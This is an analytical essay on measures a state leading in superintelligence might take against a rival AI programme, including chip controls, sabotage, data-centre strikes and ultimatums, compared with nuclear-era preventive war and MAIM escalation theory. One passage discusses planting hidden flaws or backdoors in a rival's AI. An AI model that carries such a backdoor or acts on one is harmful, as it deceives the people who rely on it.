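The mildest measure is denial, which means keeping chips, model files, knowledge or equipment from a rival without damaging what it already has. Sabotage goes further by damaging a rival's AI programme covertly or deniably, and open attack goes further still. The delays in this table are rough guesses, because states have little or no experience of using most of these measures against an AI programme.

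| Measure | What it affects | Possible delay | Visibility | How the rival recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | Computing power the rival has yet to buy | Months to years if begun early | Public | Smuggling, its own chips, better algorithms |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | The rival's ability to make its own chips | Years | Public | Building its own machines |
| Protecting model files | The shortcut of theft | Whatever time theft would have saved | Mostly hidden | Its own research, or a later theft |
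| Economic pressure | Money and supplies | Uncertain | Public | Other trading partners, cuts elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Training runs, networks, power | Days to months per attack | Hidden at first | Backups, repairs, better security |
| Strikes on data centres | Chips, buildings, power | Months to years | Obvious | Spare chips, rebuilding underground |
| Ultimatum | The rival government's decision to go on | As long as it believes the threat | Private or public | Continuing in secret |

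### Export controls

Export controls limit how many chips a rival can add, but they don't take away the ones it already has. Suppose a rival needs a million chips, has 200,000 and adds 40,000 a month. It will have enough in 20 months. Controls that halve its supply would delay it by another 20 months. But if the leader waits until the rival has 840,000 chips, the same controls would delay it by only four months. A leader that doesn't impose export controls until it has superintelligence may therefore delay its rival very little.

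Better algorithms can also cancel the effect. If they let the rival in the first case manage with 500,000 chips, it will have enough in 15 months even with its supply halved, sooner than it originally expected without controls.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to work, but the rival also takes longer to get around them, because it has to learn to build the machines before it can make the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

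The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The controls have not put China years behind. Chinese models still trail American ones by months, and the gap on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests narrowed between 2025 and July 2026.

This doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since China might have caught up completely without them. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. The United States has also loosened its controls several times, so nobody has seen what strict, steady controls would do.

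Copying may explain part of the small gap. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a better one. Distillation can give a company good scores with fewer chips than the original developer needed. But the company needs the better model's answers, and a leader that kept its superintelligence for its own use would not sell them.

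Scores are also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models. Chip controls might therefore be better at limiting what a rival can do with superintelligence than at keeping the rival from getting it. They have probably slowed China somewhat, but there is no good estimate of how much.

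If China led, it would have a harder time than the United States in cutting off its rival's supply of chips, because American allies make the best chips and the equipment for making them. China would have to look for other things its rival needs.

### Protecting the model files

Tightening security at home is the least provocative step a leader can take and may be the most urgent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that the leading American developers are far from able to withstand a determined attack by a foreign state. It warns of gaps in cyber and physical security, employees whom Beijing could pressure through family or money, and Chinese components in American data centres that might contain backdoors.

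The attackers seem to be getting better too. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related cyber activity rose 150% in 2024. Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. After the telecommunications breaches, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

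Good security can stop a rival from catching up by theft, but it doesn't slow the rival's own work. If the rival could build superintelligence by itself in eight months, security preserves the leader's advantage for at most eight months. One successful theft can undo years of good security, because the leader can't get the stolen files back.

*America's Superintelligence Project* says that a large fraction of researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If the government excluded them all for security reasons, it would lose many skilled and innocent people, some of whom would presumably go home and do the same work there.

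### Economic pressure

A leader could restrict the rival's trade, investment and access to banks as well as its access to chips. This would affect the AI programme slowly, mainly by making money and supplies scarce. A government that thought its independence depended on superintelligence would cut nearly everything else before the AI programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions and a very small economy.

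A rival can also respond with economic pressure of its own. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and electronics. It restricted these exports during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, and suspended some of the restrictions after the two presidents met that autumn. The episode suggests that either country could hurt the other badly, but that neither could easily keep up the pressure for years.

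A superintelligence might help the leader replace the goods it used to import. The leader could then sustain a longer trade war, although it would still need time to build the mines and factories.

### Stokes's options for a state that is behind

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, discusses harsher measures in *Superpowers and AGI*, his August 2026 report for CNAS, but he considers a case where the United States has fallen behind China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on what the "laggard state" could do against the state in front. Stokes is writing about AGI, which need not be superintelligence.

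The leader's options include diplomacy, espionage, sabotage and bombing. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's own alleged thefts would justify this, but he notes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to collect technological secrets.

He considers cyber sabotage less likely to escalate than the other attacks. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, he argues that it might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice short of war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option, with the most risk of escalation. Data centres are vulnerable to ordinary bombs, but bombing them would cross a line that the United States and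 China have never crossed with each other.

CNAS wants the government to run an exercise that tests when and how it might intervene. Stokes says agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening, but does not recommend an immediate attack.

A leader has the same options, with some changes. It doesn't need to steal the technology, and it has more to offer or threaten in negotiations. Its cyberattacks should be more effective if its superintelligence is good at finding weaknesses in software. But its bombing would be no less visible, and for the first few months it would have the same bombers and missiles as before.

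### How easy is sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues base their whole proposal on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They made the same case in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* and urged the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Interrupting a project is easier than delaying it for long. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers save copies along the way. If a run crashes on day 90 and the last copy is a day old, the developer loses one day of work plus the time it takes to repair the system. Damage that nobody notices causes a much longer delay. If an attacker has been corrupting the run since day 20 and the developer finds out on day 90, the developer has to go back 70 days, or start again if it can't tell when the corruption began.

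Delaney describes a subtler option, in which a state plants hidden flaws in a rival's AI, or merely claims to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use its system for anything military. Even a false claim could make the rival spend months checking its system, at least the first time. This appeals to a leader that fears the rival's power.

Secretly tampering with a rival's superintelligence makes little sense for a leader that fears an accident. The tampering would presumably make the system less likely to do what its makers intend, and the rival might run it anyway. A leader worried about misalignment should want a rival's training run either to stop completely or to go well.

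Sabotage also tends to get harder with repetition. Once the rival discovers an attack, it can repair the weakness, cut its systems off from outside networks and watch its staff more closely. A superintelligence might keep finding new ways in, but the rival will have increasingly capable AI looking for the same weaknesses, with much fuller access to the rival's own systems.

Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays the other side by at least six months. He gives a 60% chance that China would delay an American project by that much if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. This estimate is only weak evidence that covert sabotage would be easy, because it combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed and covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons.

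### Could strikes on data centres work?

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the threat is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats a point he made with two colleagues, that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious moment to attack.

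Whether an attack would work depends mainly on the number of targets. Delaney replies to doubts like these that computing power is now very centralized and relatively easy to destroy. If a rival can train a superintelligence only in three or four enormous data centres, the leader doesn't need to hit hundreds of buildings. Mazarr's objection is much stronger if the rival can spread the work across the country or move it into hardened underground sites. Delaney could be right now and Mazarr later, since a state that expects an attack has good reason to disperse its data centres. But Delaney points out that dispersing or hardening a programme would take a lot of time and money, so the threat of attack alone might slow the rival down.

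Destroying most of a country's chips might not stop its most important project. Suppose a rival uses 20% of its chips to develop superintelligence and the rest for banks, shops and ordinary research. A strike destroys 80% of all its chips, including all those used by the project. If the government has a recent copy of the model and gives the project every remaining chip, leaving none for other uses, the work can continue at nearly the old speed.

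If the project was already using all its chips, losing 80% of them would be a disaster. A training run with three months left would need about 15 months on the remaining chips. Export controls would make the loss last longer. A rival that lost 400,000 chips and could get 40,000 a month would need ten months to replace them, or 20 if controls had halved its supply.

The strike would also have to come before the rival finished building superintelligence. Afterwards the rival's government could keep copies of the model in many places, and the leader would have to destroy enough chips to prevent the rival from running it. Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes assassinating leading researchers. This would be murder, and it would achieve less as AI took over more of the research.

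Iranian attacks hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States. TechRadar claims that the attacks knocked American military systems offline, but gives no source. The strikes show that data centres have become targets in war. They are weaker evidence about whether strikes could stop an AI programme, because these were commercial sites in small countries close to Iran. A cloud customer can often move its work to another region long before the building is repaired, but a rival whose only large training site was destroyed would have to wait for repairs, unless it had prepared a second site.

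The most destructive option Delaney lists is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids across a continent, and he thinks it could set AI development back by years. It would also cut off power to hospitals and water systems, and no government could be expected to treat it as a limited attack on data centres.

Rivals have already been warned that their data centres could be attacked. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a response in the Chinese state press to Stokes's report, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". A Chinese planner who has read either will already be considering the risk of attack when deciding where to put the next data centre. Mazarr wants the United States to prepare for attacks too, by hiding, dispersing and defending its own sites.

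### An ultimatum

The leader could instead threaten to attack unless its rival stopped and admitted inspectors. If the rival agreed, this would delay it for longer than bombing would, and nobody would have to die. The leader would have to demand something inspectors could check, such as a limit on the size of data centres. A demand to stop "building superintelligence" would lead to repeated disputes because, as Mazarr says, there may be no clear threshold.

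Whether the rival agrees depends largely on its nuclear weapons. If its government expects them to survive an attack, it can refuse, and the leader must then either back down or risk its own cities. LawAI, like Fearon, doubts that AI could easily remove the protection these weapons provide.

The rival could also pretend to agree. An ultimatum gives it weeks to hide copies of its files and move chips, so if the leader then has to strike, it may find less to hit. A sudden strike avoids this but gives up the chance of a settlement.

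### Delay or permanent prevention?

Nearly every measure on the scale delays the rival, and a delay can be very valuable. During a fast intelligence explosion, six more months could allow years' worth of safety research, or give the leader a chance to negotiate before its advantage disappears. A leader that wants a delay should know how it will use the time, because the rival will resume its work angrier and better protected.

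To stop a rival for good, the leader would have to find every new attempt for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly. If it had a 90% chance of finding each secret project in time, and the rival tried ten times, the leader would have about a 65% chance of missing at least one.

The search also gets harder as algorithms improve. If superintelligence took 320,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would take 10,000 in five years and about 300 in ten, which would fit in an ordinary office building. These figures are invented, but any steady improvement would eventually make the project too small for satellites to detect.

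Nuclear programmes are easier to find than AGI projects. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that nuclear programmes need enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. CNAS recommends tracking these inputs. That could reveal a huge new data centre, but it would be much less useful for finding a small project that used chips a company had bought for something else.

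A superintelligence could help detect a rival's secret AI work by reading intercepted messages, comparing electricity use with declared activity, and noticing when talented researchers disappear from public life. It might do this far better than any existing intelligence agency. But foreign inspectors would often have to check its suspicions on the ground, and a nuclear-armed rival can keep them out.

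The leader could get lasting access in two ways. It could control the rival's territory or government, which requires the kind of victory that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent, or it could get the rival to consent to inspections by offering something valuable in return. A leader that can't conquer its rival will therefore eventually need an agreement, and the harsher measures are useful only if they make a good agreement more likely.

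## What happened when states faced this choice over nuclear weapons?

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. During those four years American leaders had most of the options that a state leading in AI would have. They kept their designs secret and offered an agreement with inspections, but neither stopped the Soviet programme. They also heard proposals for war, which President Truman rejected. Later governments faced a similar choice over the nuclear programmes of China, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and some of them attacked.

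### The American monopoly

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later famous for campaigning against nuclear weapons, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviets to give in, but was willing to risk a war if they didn't. Years later he denied having said this, then admitted it. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the bomb and founded game theory, favoured an outright attack. According to his obituary in *Life*, he said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

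Some of the people in charge of American weapons held similar views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm allies make atomic bombs and would destroy the capacity of any other country that tried. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread after 1945 and influenced planning. He adds that officers often spoke of it cryptically because it went against an American ideal of never striking first.

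The loudest calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned him. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* shows that many officials in the early 1950s took such ideas seriously because they saw the American lead shrinking.

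That is roughly what the theory of preventive war predicts, except that the pressure came too late to save the monopoly, partly because Americans had overestimated how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given them the design.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would inspect all countries for secret work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

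The Soviet Union responded by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then discuss controls. It also wanted to keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan required Soviet consent and never took effect.

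Each side asked the other to become vulnerable first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have admitted inspectors and given up their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. They would also have had to trust a UN majority that usually voted with Washington. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories.

A better offer might still have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and he may have been unwilling to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. But the episode suggests a risk in offering a rival a share in superintelligence. If the leading state keeps sole control until the last stage of the agreement, the rival has good reason to keep working in secret until then.

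### Why Truman refused to use force

The United States had far fewer bombs than most people imagined. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Even a much larger attack would not have won the war. According to the historian David Holloway, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee in 1948 to study an atomic air offensive, and it reported in May 1949 that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe. American planners doubted they could stop that advance, so a war to protect the West from a future Soviet bomb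 would probably have begun with the loss of France and West Germany.

Officials considered the argument again after the Soviet test. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the State Department official Paul Nitze, recounts how he and a small team wrote a new national strategy, also called NSC-68, between February and April 1950. Nitze then thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. His team estimated that the Soviets might have 200 bombs by the middle of 1954, enough to do the United States grave damage. They still rejected preventive war, because they didn't think an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender and they expected the Soviets to respond by taking most of Europe and Asia. They added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that it was just. The team proposed a large military build-up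 instead.

Truman publicly objected to preventive war on moral grounds, calling it "the weapon of dictators" in September 1950. It is hard to tell how much this objection mattered by itself, because during the American nuclear monopoly military advice also weighed against war. The next administration is a slightly better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower worried in a memorandum about the cost of deterring the Soviets forever, and wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war in 1954, but by then the Soviets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the decision was still not made on moral grounds alone.

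Truman decided against a preventive war on the Soviet Union, which would have killed millions. The Soviet bomb did not lead to a nuclear war, and the United States kept its independence. But Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of his first nuclear test, and some historians think the bomb had made him bolder. The long peace is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year from 1949 to 2026, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one.

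### The United States and China, 1961 to 1964

In the early 1960s, American officials feared that China would behave more recklessly with nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the fullest account of what they considered, and it draws on then newly declassified documents. The Kennedy administration began with a huge intelligence effort. Its options came to include bombing, covert paramilitary raids and joint pressure with Moscow. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that Kennedy's aides and the CIA discussed preventive military action with senior officials from Taiwan.

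One proposal shows how uneasy American officials were about attacking openly. William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, mentioned the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets this as a bombing disguised as an accident, perhaps arranged with the Soviets, and raises the question of how anyone could have staged it so deep inside China.

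In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

A State Department study completed in October 1963 questioned the main premise. Its author, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little. According to the National Security Archive, he understood that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring an attack on its territory. But American nuclear forces would remain so much larger that China could not safely use its own to support aggression. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes him as expecting problems like the existing ones, such as border wars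 and support for revolutionaries. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

The title of that article overstates one study's influence. Johnson also pointed out in 1964 that the United States could not be sure it knew where all the important facilities were. He was right to worry, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and learned from the debris that it used enriched uranium. In August 1964 they also thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate less likely to start a nuclear war, and the Soviets again declined to help. In September his senior advisers told him they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

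Robert Johnson's forecast held up well. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it didn't use them as cover for a major invasion. In 1969, during border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Three years later, President Nixon went to Beijing to seek China's help against the Soviet Union. That visit would have been very unlikely if the United States had attacked China in 1964.

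The United States left China's nuclear programme alone, and this had drawbacks too. The Chinese test strengthened the case for a bomb in India, which carried out its own nuclear test ten years later. Johnson's comparison of forces was accurate for the 1960s but could not cover the next 60 years, in which China's programme grew into the arsenal that would protect its data centres from an American attack today.

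### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, a few months before it was due to start. Many people still regard the raid as the model of a successful preventive attack. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva sums up their view that it ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor, a harder and slower route to a bomb. The new programme was very inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. The raid may therefore have delayed Iraq's technical progress while making it much more determined to acquire nuclear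 weapons.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's raid on the reactor substantially delayed Iraq's program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the years of intrusive inspections that followed finally stopped Iraq, and the raid might have a very different reputation today if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The inspectors found more than 20 nuclear sites, and American planners had known about only two of them when the war began.

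Syria is the case that turned out best for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build in the Syrian desert. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and apparently never tried to replace it. Syria also didn't retaliate. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, which spared President Assad a public humiliation that he might have felt obliged to answer.

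Syria had one essential building, foreign help it couldn't easily replace, and no working alternative. A government just starting an AI programme with smuggled chips might be in a similar position. A rival with thousands of researchers, its own chipmakers and many data centres would be much more like Iraq in 1990. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but that states with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts underground.

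### Iran, from Stuxnet to open war

**Stuxnet**, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts think it wrecked about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Some American officials claimed it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but others doubted this because Iran replaced the machines and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, which American prosecutors later blamed for attacks on American banks.

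In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its centrifuges and uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* explains that, for at least ten years, these limits would have kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

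In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its scientists, and American bombers then struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Iran suspended inspections of the bombed sites, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could no longer verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

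According to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme*, American intelligence agencies estimated before these attacks that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need about nine months to a year. The attacks therefore added roughly three to nine months. Both estimates count from a decision to build a bomb, which Iran may not have made. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that neither the attackers nor the IAEA had produced evidence of such a decision.

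The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time hitting mostly conventional military targets. Two months of bombing did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. According to the Miami Herald, this suggests that further delay may require destroying or removing Iran's uranium, much of which is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in 2025 that American weapons could not destroy the deepest facilities there.

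Others think the attacks achieved more. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found severe damage to the sites and personnel Iran would need to turn uranium into a weapon. In October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair any damaged facility since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). That is a success for the attackers, although inspectors can only report what they can see. In November the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked about another enrichment facility nearby, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day Israel first attacked. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control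 Association, 2026) presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium there.

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and fired at Israel and American allies in the Gulf. A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. By November the US Department of Defense estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war.

Attitudes to the bomb have also hardened inside Iran. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat who opposes building one, says members of parliament talk openly about doing so, and one wants nuclear tests as soon as possible. He adds that 32 former officials have demanded that Iran leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once. The government said in November that it had not suspended its treaty commitments, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026). But its nuclear chief,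 Mohammad Eslami, rejects the UN watchdog's demands for inspections because it won't condemn the attacks. He also says Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

On these estimates, the 2015 agreement kept Iran further from a bomb than the bombing has so far. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed at least a year just to make the uranium for a bomb. It would now need nine months to a year to make the uranium and build the bomb. The agreement also did much less harm than the bombing, and more was known about what Iran was doing because inspectors could count its uranium. But some of the agreement's limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, and it lasted only until a new US president abandoned it.

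### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

People remember the attacks and forget the crises in which nothing happened, so famous cases can mislead. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) therefore collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They count the American debate about China as serious consideration. They then tested which features of the two countries were statistically associated with attacking or seriously considering it.

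Attacks or serious plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was nearly three times its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Other researchers later reproduced the numbers from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were the right ones.

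Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation kept states from attacking. States accepted severe consequences when they thought a rival's bomb would be a serious threat. This is worrying for anyone who expects similar fears to restrain a leader in AI.

But in nearly all the cases where states actually attacked, the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A rare exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. Many of the attacks also happened during wars that had already begun, such as the Allied raids on heavy water production in occupied Norway. The data therefore provide very little evidence about whether a state would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop a new technology. The sample is also small. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts only a little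 over a dozen occasions on which states targeted nuclear facilities.

If the pattern carried over to AI, an American leader would be more tempted to attack China than a Chinese leader would be to attack the United States, because China is an autocracy. The two countries' diverging interests and their history of fighting each other in Korea would apply equally to both leaders. A Chinese planner who read the study might see American fear of authoritarian AI as a threat in itself.

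### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between policymakers, who want lessons from nuclear history, and good historians, who emphasise uncertainty and what doesn't generalise. That tension is unavoidable with so few cases, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that are directly relevant to the leader's choice.

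**Fissile material is harder to copy than software.** Iran's uranium took years and thousands of machines to enrich, and a kilogram used in one bomb can't be used in another. If the United States can't find or destroy a few hundred kilograms of it in known tunnels, a leading state has little hope of destroying every copy of an AI system's weights.

Chips are a better parallel to centrifuges, because a programme needs large numbers of them, few factories can make the best ones, and bombs can destroy them. But countries have few uses for centrifuges that enrich uranium to 60%, while hospitals, banks and universities all use AI chips. A hidden enrichment plant is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but an inspector who finds a data centre may have to learn what its chips had been used for to tell whether a country cheated.

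**A bomb test is easier to recognise than a superintelligence.** An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the news in September 1949. After that, nobody could argue that there was still time to prevent a Soviet bomb. A rival could run its first superintelligence for months without any such signal, so the leading state might attack a programme that had already succeeded, or one that was years from doing so.

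The nuclear threshold was less clear before a test, though. For more than a year before Israel attacked, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and governments disagreed about what it intended. The years before a test are therefore a better guide to AI than the test itself. American intelligence misjudged the timing of the first Soviet test in 1949 and the first Chinese test in 1964, even though it had physical programmes to watch.

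**The balance of power may change faster.** The Soviet Union needed about two decades after its first test to build a nuclear force comparable to America's, and China has still not done so. Robert Johnson said in 1963 that a few Chinese bombs would not change much, which was reasonable because bombs can't design better bombs. A rival superintelligence might design better successors and overtake the leader within months. If so, the leader would lose more by waiting than Truman did, and would have less time to learn whether its fears were justified.

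A delay also matters more when progress is fast. Six months was a small gain from bombing Iran, but it could be a very large one during an intelligence explosion. To get that delay, the leader would have to act against a rival that could destroy its cities. Neither Truman nor Lyndon Johnson faced such a rival when they decided that an attack was not worth the risk.

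## How could preventive action lead to a wider war?

A leading state that tries to stop a single AI programme could end up in a much larger war. The rival could attack first because it expects the leading state to stop or dominate it. It could discover sabotage and mistake it for the start of a bigger attack. If it fears for its nuclear deterrent, it could put its weapons on alert. Fighting could also break out over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips.

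### Attacking the leader while there is still time

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known theory of why a rival would attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one would leave rivals unable to resist the state. They expect rivals to disable the project before the state can turn the AI into a weapon. If every government understood this, they argue, none would try for a monopoly, and superintelligence would be delayed.

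One proposed escalation ladder starts with spying on developers' messages and phones. A rival might then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, and then missiles. At the top of the ladder, it would attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, stresses that MAIM relies on acting before an attack. A rival could therefore attack the leader just for being ahead.

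The theory is mainly about states approaching superintelligence, but it also applies to a leader that has just reached it. Such a leader may need months or years to turn its AI into military power, and until then a rival could still attack its data centres. If the rival suspects that the leader plans to shut down the rival's AI programme, it has even more reason to attack.

The leader could try to protect itself by moving its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A rival would probably notice the work and conclude that it was running out of time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such fortification to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because it could have upset mutual deterrence.

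Delaney restates the theory as three premises, with the United States ahead and China behind:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will carry out attacks that delay the American programme by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

He gives the first premise a probability of about 70% and each of the others about 60%, so the chance of all three is roughly 25%. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That would not necessarily lead to war, because the United States could repair the damage and continue without retaliating. But if MAIM did lead to a great-power war, it would probably begin this way.

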